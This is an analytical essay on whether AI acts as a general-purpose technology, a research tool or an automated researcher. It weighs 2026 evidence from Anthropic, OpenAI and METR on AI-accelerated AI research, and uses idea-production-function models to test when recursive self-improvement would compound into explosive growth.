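- Software for functional brain scans changed how scientists study the brain, and the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse, did the same for biomedical research. Neither is any use to an aerospace engineer.
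- Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks to make predictions from large amounts of data, could do both.

They say that only a handful of earlier inventions did both, and each had an enormous effect. Their best example is the optical lens, which was directly useful in spectacles but also made whole new fields of research possible through microscopes and telescopes. They expect the same of deep learning if it fits the description, and think its effect on growth through research could be larger than its near-term effect on jobs and productivity.

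One study sorted 95,840 publications on AI from 1990 to 2015 by approach and subject to see whether deep learning was spreading like a general-purpose technology. By the end of the period, nearly two-thirds of new AI publications were outside computer science. The table compares the number of publications on learning systems, which include deep learning, in two three-year periods.

| Field | 2004–2006 | 2013–2015 | Change |
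|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 271 | 970 | +258% |
| Biology | 258 | 600 | +133% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | +123% |
| Materials science | 209 | 429 | +105% |
| Economics | 292 | 423 | +45% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | +18% |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | −1% |

This is good evidence that researchers in many fields took up the method, but weak evidence that they discovered more as a result. A biologist who publishes a paper using a neural network might otherwise have published a different paper. Cockburn and colleagues claim only that the figures support the idea that the method is a general-purpose technology. Their data end before the current generation of AI systems, so the data can't show which type of technology those systems are.

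### Does generative AI qualify?

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (spring 2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues updated their case that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool that aids research, like the microscope.

A general-purpose technology must pass three tests, and continued improvement is the easiest one to show for AI. The economists rightly separate doing more with more resources from doing more with the same resources, because only the second raises productivity. AI developers have done a lot of both. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. The price of a given amount of computing also fell by a factor of nearly sixty in seventeen years. A graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and one that cost $299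 in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion.

Generative AI also prompts further inventions, such as the chat window that made the models easy to use, assistants inside office software, tools that let robots use AI models, and agents that can write and test code on their own.

The evidence that AI is widely used is weaker. In March 2026, about 17% of American firms in a representative Census Bureau survey used AI of any kind. A McKinsey survey from November 2025 put the figure at 88%, but its sample wasn't representative and included many large corporations. Gallup found in late 2025 that half of American workers had used AI at work, though only 13% used it every day.

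As a microscope, generative AI can help in all four ways that Baily and colleagues list. It can sharpen imperfect images and fill gaps in data. It can analyse large collections of text for opinions or biases. Researchers can do some of their work with fewer facilities by using it to build digital twins, which are computer models of real systems such as a production line or a patient. It also drafts literature reviews and grant applications, but Baily and colleagues aren't sure that this saves time once people have checked and edited the drafts.

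They support this with three indicators, none of which measures research productivity.

The number of AI-related patents in the United States started rising in 2018, soon was 50% higher, and has stayed at that level since 2019. Most of that rise came years before ChatGPT. The count also includes inventions in AI whether or not AI helped make them.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorted millions of conversations by task. Scientists account for 0.9% of American workers but 6.4% of the requests. But according to a 2025 analysis by Baily and colleagues, tasks related to scientific discovery make up only 0.9% of all requests. Scientists seem to use Claude mostly for the same things as other people, such as programming.

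The last indicator comes from companies' earnings calls. The number of companies that mentioned AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover" rose suddenly in 2023, to about 60 a quarter. The count could include companies that talked about doing research on AI, as well as those that used AI in their research.

Early versions of their work cited a 2024 study in which AI greatly sped up discovery in materials science. They removed the study after its author's university and prominent researchers questioned its veracity, and added that credible evidence on AI's contribution to discovery would be timely. Generative AI clearly has the features of a research tool, but how much more research it produces needs to be measured directly.

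Baily and colleagues are also cautious about timing. Engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity gains that economists credit to information technology came about fifty years later. Firms had to reorganise before they could make good use of computers, and many will have to do so again for AI. Generative AI needs to match the contribution of earlier digital technology just to keep growth where it is, so if the gains from earlier machine learning are fading, a large new gain could replace them without raising growth.

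They forecast a noteworthy rise in the level of labour productivity, though its size and timing could vary widely. They also say their argument doesn't need artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any work that people do. That makes the argument easier to defend, but it also means their conclusion doesn't support a forecast of explosive growth.

### A machine that takes the researcher's place

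The objection to the "one more invention" view needs a technology that supplies research work, where a microscope only makes each researcher's work more productive. Five properties would set it apart from a tool:

1. People could copy it. A new scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, but a copy of a trained AI system has all the original's abilities as soon as it starts running.
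2. Many copies could work at once, though with λ at 0.5 a hundred times as much research effort would produce only ten times as much new technology.
3. Money could buy more of it, which would restore the link between output and invention that the demographic transition broke.
4. It could work in most fields. A machine that could only breed corn would speed up farming and leave the rest of the economy much as it was.
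5. It could improve itself. If AI systems did the research that makes AI systems better or cheaper, research capacity could grow even with a fixed number of people and computers.

Several older technologies have some of these properties. The table considers five that helped researchers.

| Technology | Copied | Used in parallel | Bought with money | Used across fields | Helps improve itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
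| Writing | Texts, by hand | Yes, by anyone who can read | Texts, but not readers | Yes | A little |
| Printing | Texts, cheaply | Yes, by far more readers | Texts, but not readers | Yes | A little |
| Scientific method | Only by training people | Yes, with more scientists | Only by training people | Yes | Yes, as scientists refine their methods |
| Industrial laboratory | Only by hiring people | Yes, with more staff | Yes, while there are people to hire | Across much of industry | Partly, through better instruments |
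| Computer | Yes, both programs and data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, engineers use computers to design new ones |

Writing and printing made knowledge easy to copy, but a book can't apply the knowledge it contains. A thousand copies of an anatomy textbook are worth little to medicine without people who can read them. The scientific method is also easy to copy as an idea, but each new scientist has to spend years learning to use it.

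The industrial laboratory comes closer, because it gave companies a regular way to turn money into inventions. But laboratories needed scientists and engineers, so they could expand only as fast as companies could find more of them. A country can keep increasing the share of its workers in research for a long time, but not forever.

The computer is the hardest case for anyone who thinks AI is exceptional, because it has all five properties. People can copy a program in seconds and run it on as many machines as they can pay for. Nearly every science uses computers, and engineers have long used them to design better chips. Yet growth in the most advanced economies stayed near 2% a year. If those five properties were enough to speed up growth, computers should have done so already.

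Computers had all five properties, but only for part of the work of research. They took over calculation, storage and searching, but people still decided what to calculate and what the answer meant, and did this remaining work at about the same speed as before.

Writing, printing and the scientific method all came before the industrial revolution, when growth rose and stayed higher. They may have helped cause that rise, so they aren't clear examples of research tools that left growth unchanged. This weakens the comparison, because only the industrial laboratory and the computer belong mainly to the period of steady 2% growth.

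Growth might also have slowed without new research tools. In the example with λ at 1 and β at 2, research effort has to rise 4% a year to keep technology growing at 2%. If the number of researchers rose only 3% a year and better tools made up the difference, growth would eventually have fallen to 1.5% without those tools. A steady trend is therefore consistent with research tools having made a large difference. In that case, AI might also only keep the trend going.

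### How much help would be enough?

Suppose AI did nine-tenths of the work in every research project, instantly and for free. People would still have to do the remaining tenth, so the same number of researchers could finish ten times as many projects. With λ at 1 and β at 2, the growth rate of technology would jump from 2% to 20% a year. It would then fall to about 5% after ten years and 3% after twenty-five, because the easier ideas would be gone and research effort would again be growing only as fast as the number of researchers. Technology would end up about three times as advanced as it would have been otherwise, and would again grow at 2% a year.

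This possibility matters a great deal for a ten-year forecast, since technology would more than double in that time. But it is still a level effect, even though the machine helps researchers far more than computers have. So evidence that AI helps a great deal with research isn't enough to show that it will raise growth permanently.

To keep technology growing at 20% a year in this example, research effort would have to keep growing by 40% a year, which is faster than it grows now. This might happen if AI did all the research, so that the number of people no longer limited how much got done. It might also happen if people kept doing a shrinking share of the work, as HALtheWise suggested in the discussion of tractors. If the number of researchers rose 4% a year, their share of the work in each project would have to halve about every two years.

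Choosing what to study may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI. *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) calls this research judgment, which includes the ability to guess at explanations worth testing. The paper responds to the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, who think AI could change science more than any earlier tool and compare it to the creation of the scientific method. But they also expect people to keep designing instruments and asking questions that the existing data can't suggest. If they are right, AI could transform science while its pace still depends on people.

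Agrawal and colleagues contrast a "bicycle for the mind" with something closer to a self-driving bicycle, and they think it is debatable whether the AI in this vision would mainly be a tool for scientists or a replacement for them. A forecaster can look for the difference in how research organisations grow. If AI is a tool, an organisation that doubles its spending on computing without hiring anyone soon finds that its staff can't keep up. An organisation whose AI replaces scientists can keep getting more research in many fields by buying more computing, including the research that produces the next AI system.

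## Checking whether AI does research or only helps with it

At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI systems now do much of the daily work of AI research, but people still choose what to study and decide which results to trust. Neither company has shown that it can get more research just by buying more computing power. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and the most frequently quoted figures, such as the share of code AI writes, don't measure research.

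### From tool to researcher

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, applies the company's levels of staff responsibility to Claude. New employees get tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience they get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on.

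Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a more formal scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels, which the table matches to the stages between a tool and a researcher.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people still do | Epoch's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out a single step, such as a calculation or a search | Everything else | Below AL3 |
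| Assistant | Does large parts of a task under close direction | Design the work, direct it and check it | AL3, "collaborates" |
| Supervised researcher | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt | Choose the task and supervise | AL4, "leads" |
| Independent researcher | Finds a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use | Nothing that the research depends on | AL5 |

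In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call research automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers for the same cost. They add that a company could reach that point and still employ researchers, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. A laboratory that is still hiring researchers may therefore already have AI that meets this definition.

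Averages can mislead on this scale. In the earlier example, AI did nine-tenths of every research project and the extra growth still faded, because people had to do the last tenth. A forecaster therefore needs to know which work AI can't yet do and how quickly that part is shrinking.

### The work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the measured work reached AL5.

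Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models rate the work. The company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

A generous rater would have inflated the February figure too, so generosity alone doesn't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. The rise probably reflects a real change, but the size of the rise depends on where the line between "collaborates" and "leads" falls. If a lot of work in February was just short of "leads", a modest improvement in Claude could have moved much of it into that category in six months.

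The index also can't be converted into a measure of how much faster research goes. The same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74) if the 26% took no human time, the other 74% took as long as before, and the shares reflect how long people used to spend on each kind of work. In practice people spend time supervising the part that Claude leads, which lowers the figure, and get help with the rest, which raises it.

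### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' sessions with coding agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on tasks that would have taken a person longer. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition of an intern, but it also means that the system was still an assistant on many tasks of that length.

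Rising success rates don't prove that the agents improved by the same amount. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the rate can rise because people have learned what agents are good at. It could also fall as agents improve, if people give them harder work. The classifier's figures exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome, which are common in research. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

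OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. That small share is weak evidence on its own about who makes the decisions, because dropping a project takes far fewer words than writing the code for it. But OpenAI confirms that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

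The figure that got the most attention was OpenAI's report that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or the other way round. Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time has the same limitation.

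The spending figures are more useful for the argument about money and research. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million over 250 working days. So companies have already found a way to put a lot more money into each researcher's work. The researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI started counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

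### An outside look at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

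METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or near 3. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

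The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation it offers for the difference is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

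The result also depends on unreleased models. METR had scores for three that finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without such models, one could still claim that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anyone who tracks only released products will therefore be late to notice an acceleration.

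METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate would have reached 1.2 without AI's contribution. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double.

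This arithmetic makes it easier to compare METR's result with Anthropic's earlier finding. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report released with the model in September, the company found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The two results are compatible, because progress can be twice as fast as last year even if AI has not yet doubled it.

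Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

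The interviews matter more than the headline number for judging whether AI does research or only helps with it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that AI contributes to R&D mainly by helping people, not by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

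So progress in one field seems to have roughly doubled while AI was mostly an assistant. This large effect is evidence against the view that AI will matter only once it works alone. But an assistant can double progress without starting a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the present feedback at 9%, below the 15% their model requires for such a loop.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

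METR says the estimate could also be too high because the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

### Counting code as research

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code and that its engineers' code output had risen about eightfold. The Decoder noted that human review of the code had become the bottleneck. The rise in code output does not necessarily mean that research increased by the same factor.

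Suppose a researcher spends half of each project writing code and half on everything else, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 56% of the time it used to (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8), so the researcher finishes about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would finish only twice as many.

The same calculation shows that some of the extra code must be of a new kind. If every project needed as much code as before, a researcher who had spent half their time coding could at most double their output of code, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time. More likely, people now write code that wasn't worth the trouble when they had to type it themselves, such as an extra test, a chart they look at once, or a quick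 version of an idea that probably won't work. Some of that code is useful, but on average it is worth less than the code they would have written anyway.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, also argues that eight times as much code implies a much smaller gain in research. This is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. A commenter on his post described testing more product ideas than before, and faster, but finding good ones about as often.

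### Reading a company's figures as independent ones

Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI helps them are far higher than any estimate of how much faster the company's models improve. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with AI, according to gentic.news. By October, answers in informal Slack polls averaged about twelve times as much.

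| Estimate | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Own output with Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | Anthropic research staff | About 4 times |
| Own productivity with Claude Mythos 5, mid-2026 | Anthropic staff | About 6 times |
| Own productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | Anthropic staff | About 12 times |
| Progress of models, Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic | At least 1.5 times |
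| Progress of models, Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic | 1.7 times |
| Progress of models, including unreleased ones, October 2026 | METR | 1.9 times |

METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. The idea production function gives one reason the company's gain could be smaller, even if staff judged their own gains correctly. If λ is 0.5, a company whose researchers each get four times as much done makes only twice as much progress, and one whose researchers each get twelve times as much done makes about 3.5 times as much.

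They may also be wrong about themselves. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the small sample and to how Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Many news stories repeated the 26% figure and the research intern claim, but they added no evidence because they all drew on the same company post. A forecaster who finds ten articles that agree should check how many measurements they are based on. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that public knowledge of the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that there is no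 agreed measure and that each developer reports different statistics.

The companies' interests could bias the numbers in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving fast. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration," which gives it a reason to prefer a lower figure. METR is more independent because it takes donations and the companies don't pay it, though it uses their models for free and needed Anthropic's data and permission to publish.

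### Choosing what to study

AI has improved fastest at research tasks that someone else has set up. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, according to Anthropic, their scores were too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Checking published work is part of science, but whoever wrote the paper has already found a question worth asking and a way to answer it.

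Anthropic has also tested whether its models can judge what to do next in a research session, by comparing the step a model proposed with the one a person had chosen. Its best model had the better proposal 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This is the company's most interesting result, because Agrawal and colleagues thought research judgment might be the hardest part to hand over. But the test covers only part of that judgment, since someone had already chosen the project and brought it to the point where there was a next step to choose. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* reports that large gaps remained when Claude had to use judgment in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

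Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on something closer to the whole research process. They gave the agents research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged both results and rejected them.

Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and METR studied newer models in the autumn. But this test has two advantages over the company figures. People outside the laboratories ran it, and the judges knew the subject well enough to tell a sound result from one that only looked finished. The test also suggests how an index like Anthropic's could overstate progress, because an agent that takes a project from prompt to finished code has led most of the work even if the result is poor.

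Better evidence would count results. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of technical advances that AI produced among the data companies could feasibly publish. That share would come much closer to measuring research capacity than counts of code, agents or hours do, provided that someone without a stake in the answer decided what counted as an advance.

### Mathematics, software and the laboratory

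All of this evidence concerns research on AI, which is mostly done on computers. To raise growth across the economy, AI would also have to do research in medicine, materials, energy and farming.

In software and mathematics, unlike in most sciences, a computer can check many of the answers within minutes. It can run a program's tests to see whether they pass, and it can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Quick checking lets an AI system try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, and it gives developers a clear signal to train on.

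In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. On the scale above, a model that writes a correct proof of a new theorem is doing research rather than helping with it. But the number of manuscripts overstates the number of important discoveries. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians still have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted and whether it is useful for further work.

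AI is also improving at computer-based work in other sciences. R&D World reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, compared with 24.7% for the previous version. The standard error is 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. But Anthropic reported these scores itself, and a benchmark that runs at a computer terminal can't test whether a model would notice that a cell culture has gone wrong.

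Laboratory research is slower to check. Someone has to prepare the samples, run the experiment, wait, and work out whether a surprising result is real or caused by contamination. An AI system can suggest a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but it can't learn which suggestions were good until people or robots have carried them out. Corn breeders had the same problem, since each cross took a season to grow.

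Credit is also harder to assign. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported. If the group is right, people did much of the work behind the discovery, and Claude's role was closer to an assistant's. The dispute matters for a forecast because running a hundred copies of the model can't produce a hundred such discoveries if each one depends on four years of human laboratory work.

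The case that AI does research itself is therefore strongest in mathematics and parts of software, where it can produce a result and a computer can confirm it. In AI development as a whole, it is a powerful assistant that has begun to lead some of the work. The evidence is much thinner in the laboratory sciences, which produce new drugs, batteries and crops.

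## Testing whether automated research would compound

Automated research would compound if each improvement in AI produced more additional research than the next improvement required. Economists express this as a condition on λ and β, the two elasticities in the idea production function. Some published estimates for AI software meet the condition and others don't. In a rough calculation for AI as companies use it today, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, but fairly small changes to the inputs reverse that result.

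### A production tool, a research tool and an AI researcher

In the idea production function, the growth rate of technology is R^λ ÷ A^β. Comparing three cases with fixed numbers of people and computers tests whether this growth rate can rise on its own.

A production tool, such as a tractor, raises output without changing research effort. A one-off research tool, such as a microscope, might double research effort, but only once.

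AI researchers are different because better AI means more of them. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that a given computer can do. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is C × A, where C is computing power. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, substitutes this into the idea production function. Dividing by A gives

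growth rate of technology = C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With C fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal.

The table shows how many years each doubling of technology takes when λ is 0.6. Every case starts at a pace that would make the first doubling take one year, but the research tool speeds up progress immediately.

| Case | β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
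|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production tool | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.52 | 6.5 |
| One-off research tool | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 4.3 |
| AI researchers | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Production tool | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.87 | 3.48 | 274 |
| One-off research tool | 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.23 | 2.30 | 181 |
| AI researchers | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.52 | 6.5 |

Progress accelerates only with AI researchers and β at 0.3. Each doubling of technology then takes about 19% less time than the last, so technology improves a thousandfold in under five years. Taken literally, the equation implies that technology becomes infinite after 5.3 years. With AI researchers and β at 0.9, each doubling takes about 23% more time than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes thirty years.

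AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation isn't enough to make research compound. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, which raises the output of new ideas by 52% (2^0.6 is about 1.52). It also makes the next percentage point of progress harder to achieve, by 23% if β is 0.3 and by 87% if β is 0.9. The increase in output therefore outweighs the added difficulty when β is 0.3 but not when it is 0.9.

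The head start from the one-off research tool fades, as it did with the AI assistant that never improved. With β at 0.3, the third doubling takes a year, as long as the first would have taken without the tool.

Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people define recursive self-improvement as a technology contributing to its own improvement, which could describe almost any technology in human history. Smiths, for example, used iron tools to make better iron tools. Anyone arguing that AI is different has to show that its feedback loop is stronger than earlier ones.

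### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, λ ÷ β, can be worked out from history. When technology grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is how many times technology has doubled for each doubling of research effort. The ratio is 2 in the example with β at 0.3 and two-thirds in the example with β at 0.9. AI researchers set off an acceleration if the ratio for AI software is above 1.

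For the American economy as a whole, the ratio is far below 1. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Research effort has risen many times over since the 1930s, but growth hasn't risen with it. If effort has to double every 13 years to keep technology growing at 2% a year, each doubling of effort produces only about 0.37 of a doubling of technology. With that ratio and λ at 0.6, growth from the loop would slow quickly, because each doubling of technology would take about twice as long as the last.

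This pattern was the reason for the equation. Earlier growth models implied that more researchers should mean faster growth, but Charles Jones observed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the number of researchers had climbed without growth speeding up. He therefore built a model in which ideas can get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. Ord adds that Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because it also supported a growing population.

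The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that people who expect an intelligence explosion assume machines would keep improving themselves at a high rate for a long time, and haven't offered enough evidence for such a strong assumption. In most fields, good ideas become harder to find, slow steps hold up the fast ones, and physical resources run short.

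Thorstad is right that the burden of proof is on anyone who treats an explosion as the default. Showing that a loop exists doesn't meet that burden, as the lower half of the table shows. But his argument is weaker as a reason to forecast no acceleration at all. Forecasts for the next ten or twenty years could be badly wrong even if self-improvement lasted only a few doublings.

The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues also complicates the objection. Keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is usually quoted as proof that ideas get harder to find, and in this field they did. But an 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and transistor density doubled about twenty times over those decades, so each doubling of effort yielded nearly five doublings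 of density. A field's ratio of output doublings to effort doublings can therefore be well above 1 even while its ideas are getting harder to find.

A forecaster can't apply the ratio for the whole economy to AI, because transistor density and total factor productivity are different quantities, and doubling one isn't equivalent to doubling the other. The forecaster needs the ratio for whatever determines how many automated researchers a given stock of computers can run.

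### Adding loops together

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines," and he thought an explosion would unquestionably follow. In the terms used here, Good's machine supplies all of R, but he left out β. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism, arguing that the explosion may not happen if there are diminishing returns or a bottleneck in the loop.

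Davidson accounted for diminishing returns in his 2021 review for Open Philanthropy. If output could buy AI workers, the same diminishing returns that produced steady growth in the past would be compatible with explosive growth.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Automating research strengthens two feedback loops, a technological one between the research sectors and an economic one in which more output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

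The loops have to be added up, as a simple example shows. Suppose AI does all the research on both AI software and chips, and the number of AI researchers depends on software quality multiplied by chip quality. Each doubling of research effort produces 0.6 of a doubling in software quality and 0.6 of a doubling in chip quality. Either loop would fade on its own. Together they produce 1.2 doublings of research capacity for each doubling of effort, which is more than the one doubling required to sustain the pace, so progress accelerates.

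Partial automation counts in proportion to the share of research automated. If AI does 5% of chip research, with people doing the rest, and the ratio for chips is 5, then chips add about 0.25 (5% of 5) to the total. A software loop at 0.8 would fall short of the threshold alone, but adding chips would bring the total to about 1.05, which passes. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a small amount of automation outside software might make the difference.

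Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's growth becomes infinite. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

Full automation of software research is a very large assumption, even if the 5% sounds modest. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still choose what to study and judge the results. Anyone who uses the six-year figure in a forecast therefore has to justify both the date when software research becomes fully automated and the date when growth takes off after that.

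A threshold of 13% from earlier drafts also circulates, but the published abstract omits it and instead gives the simulation with 5% automation. The threshold is the smallest amount of automation at which growth would begin to accelerate, perhaps very slowly, and it depends on the assumed returns to research in every sector. The 5% comes from a scenario that also assumes complete automation of software research. Because the two numbers measure different things, the change from 13% to 5% doesn't show that explosive growth has become easier to reach.

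Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, separates three loops according to what AI improves. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms, which run on existing computers. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, which manufacturers then have to produce. In the chip production loop, it helps build more chips of a given design. This loop needs no new ideas, so β doesn't slow it down, but companies have to build factories and power stations.

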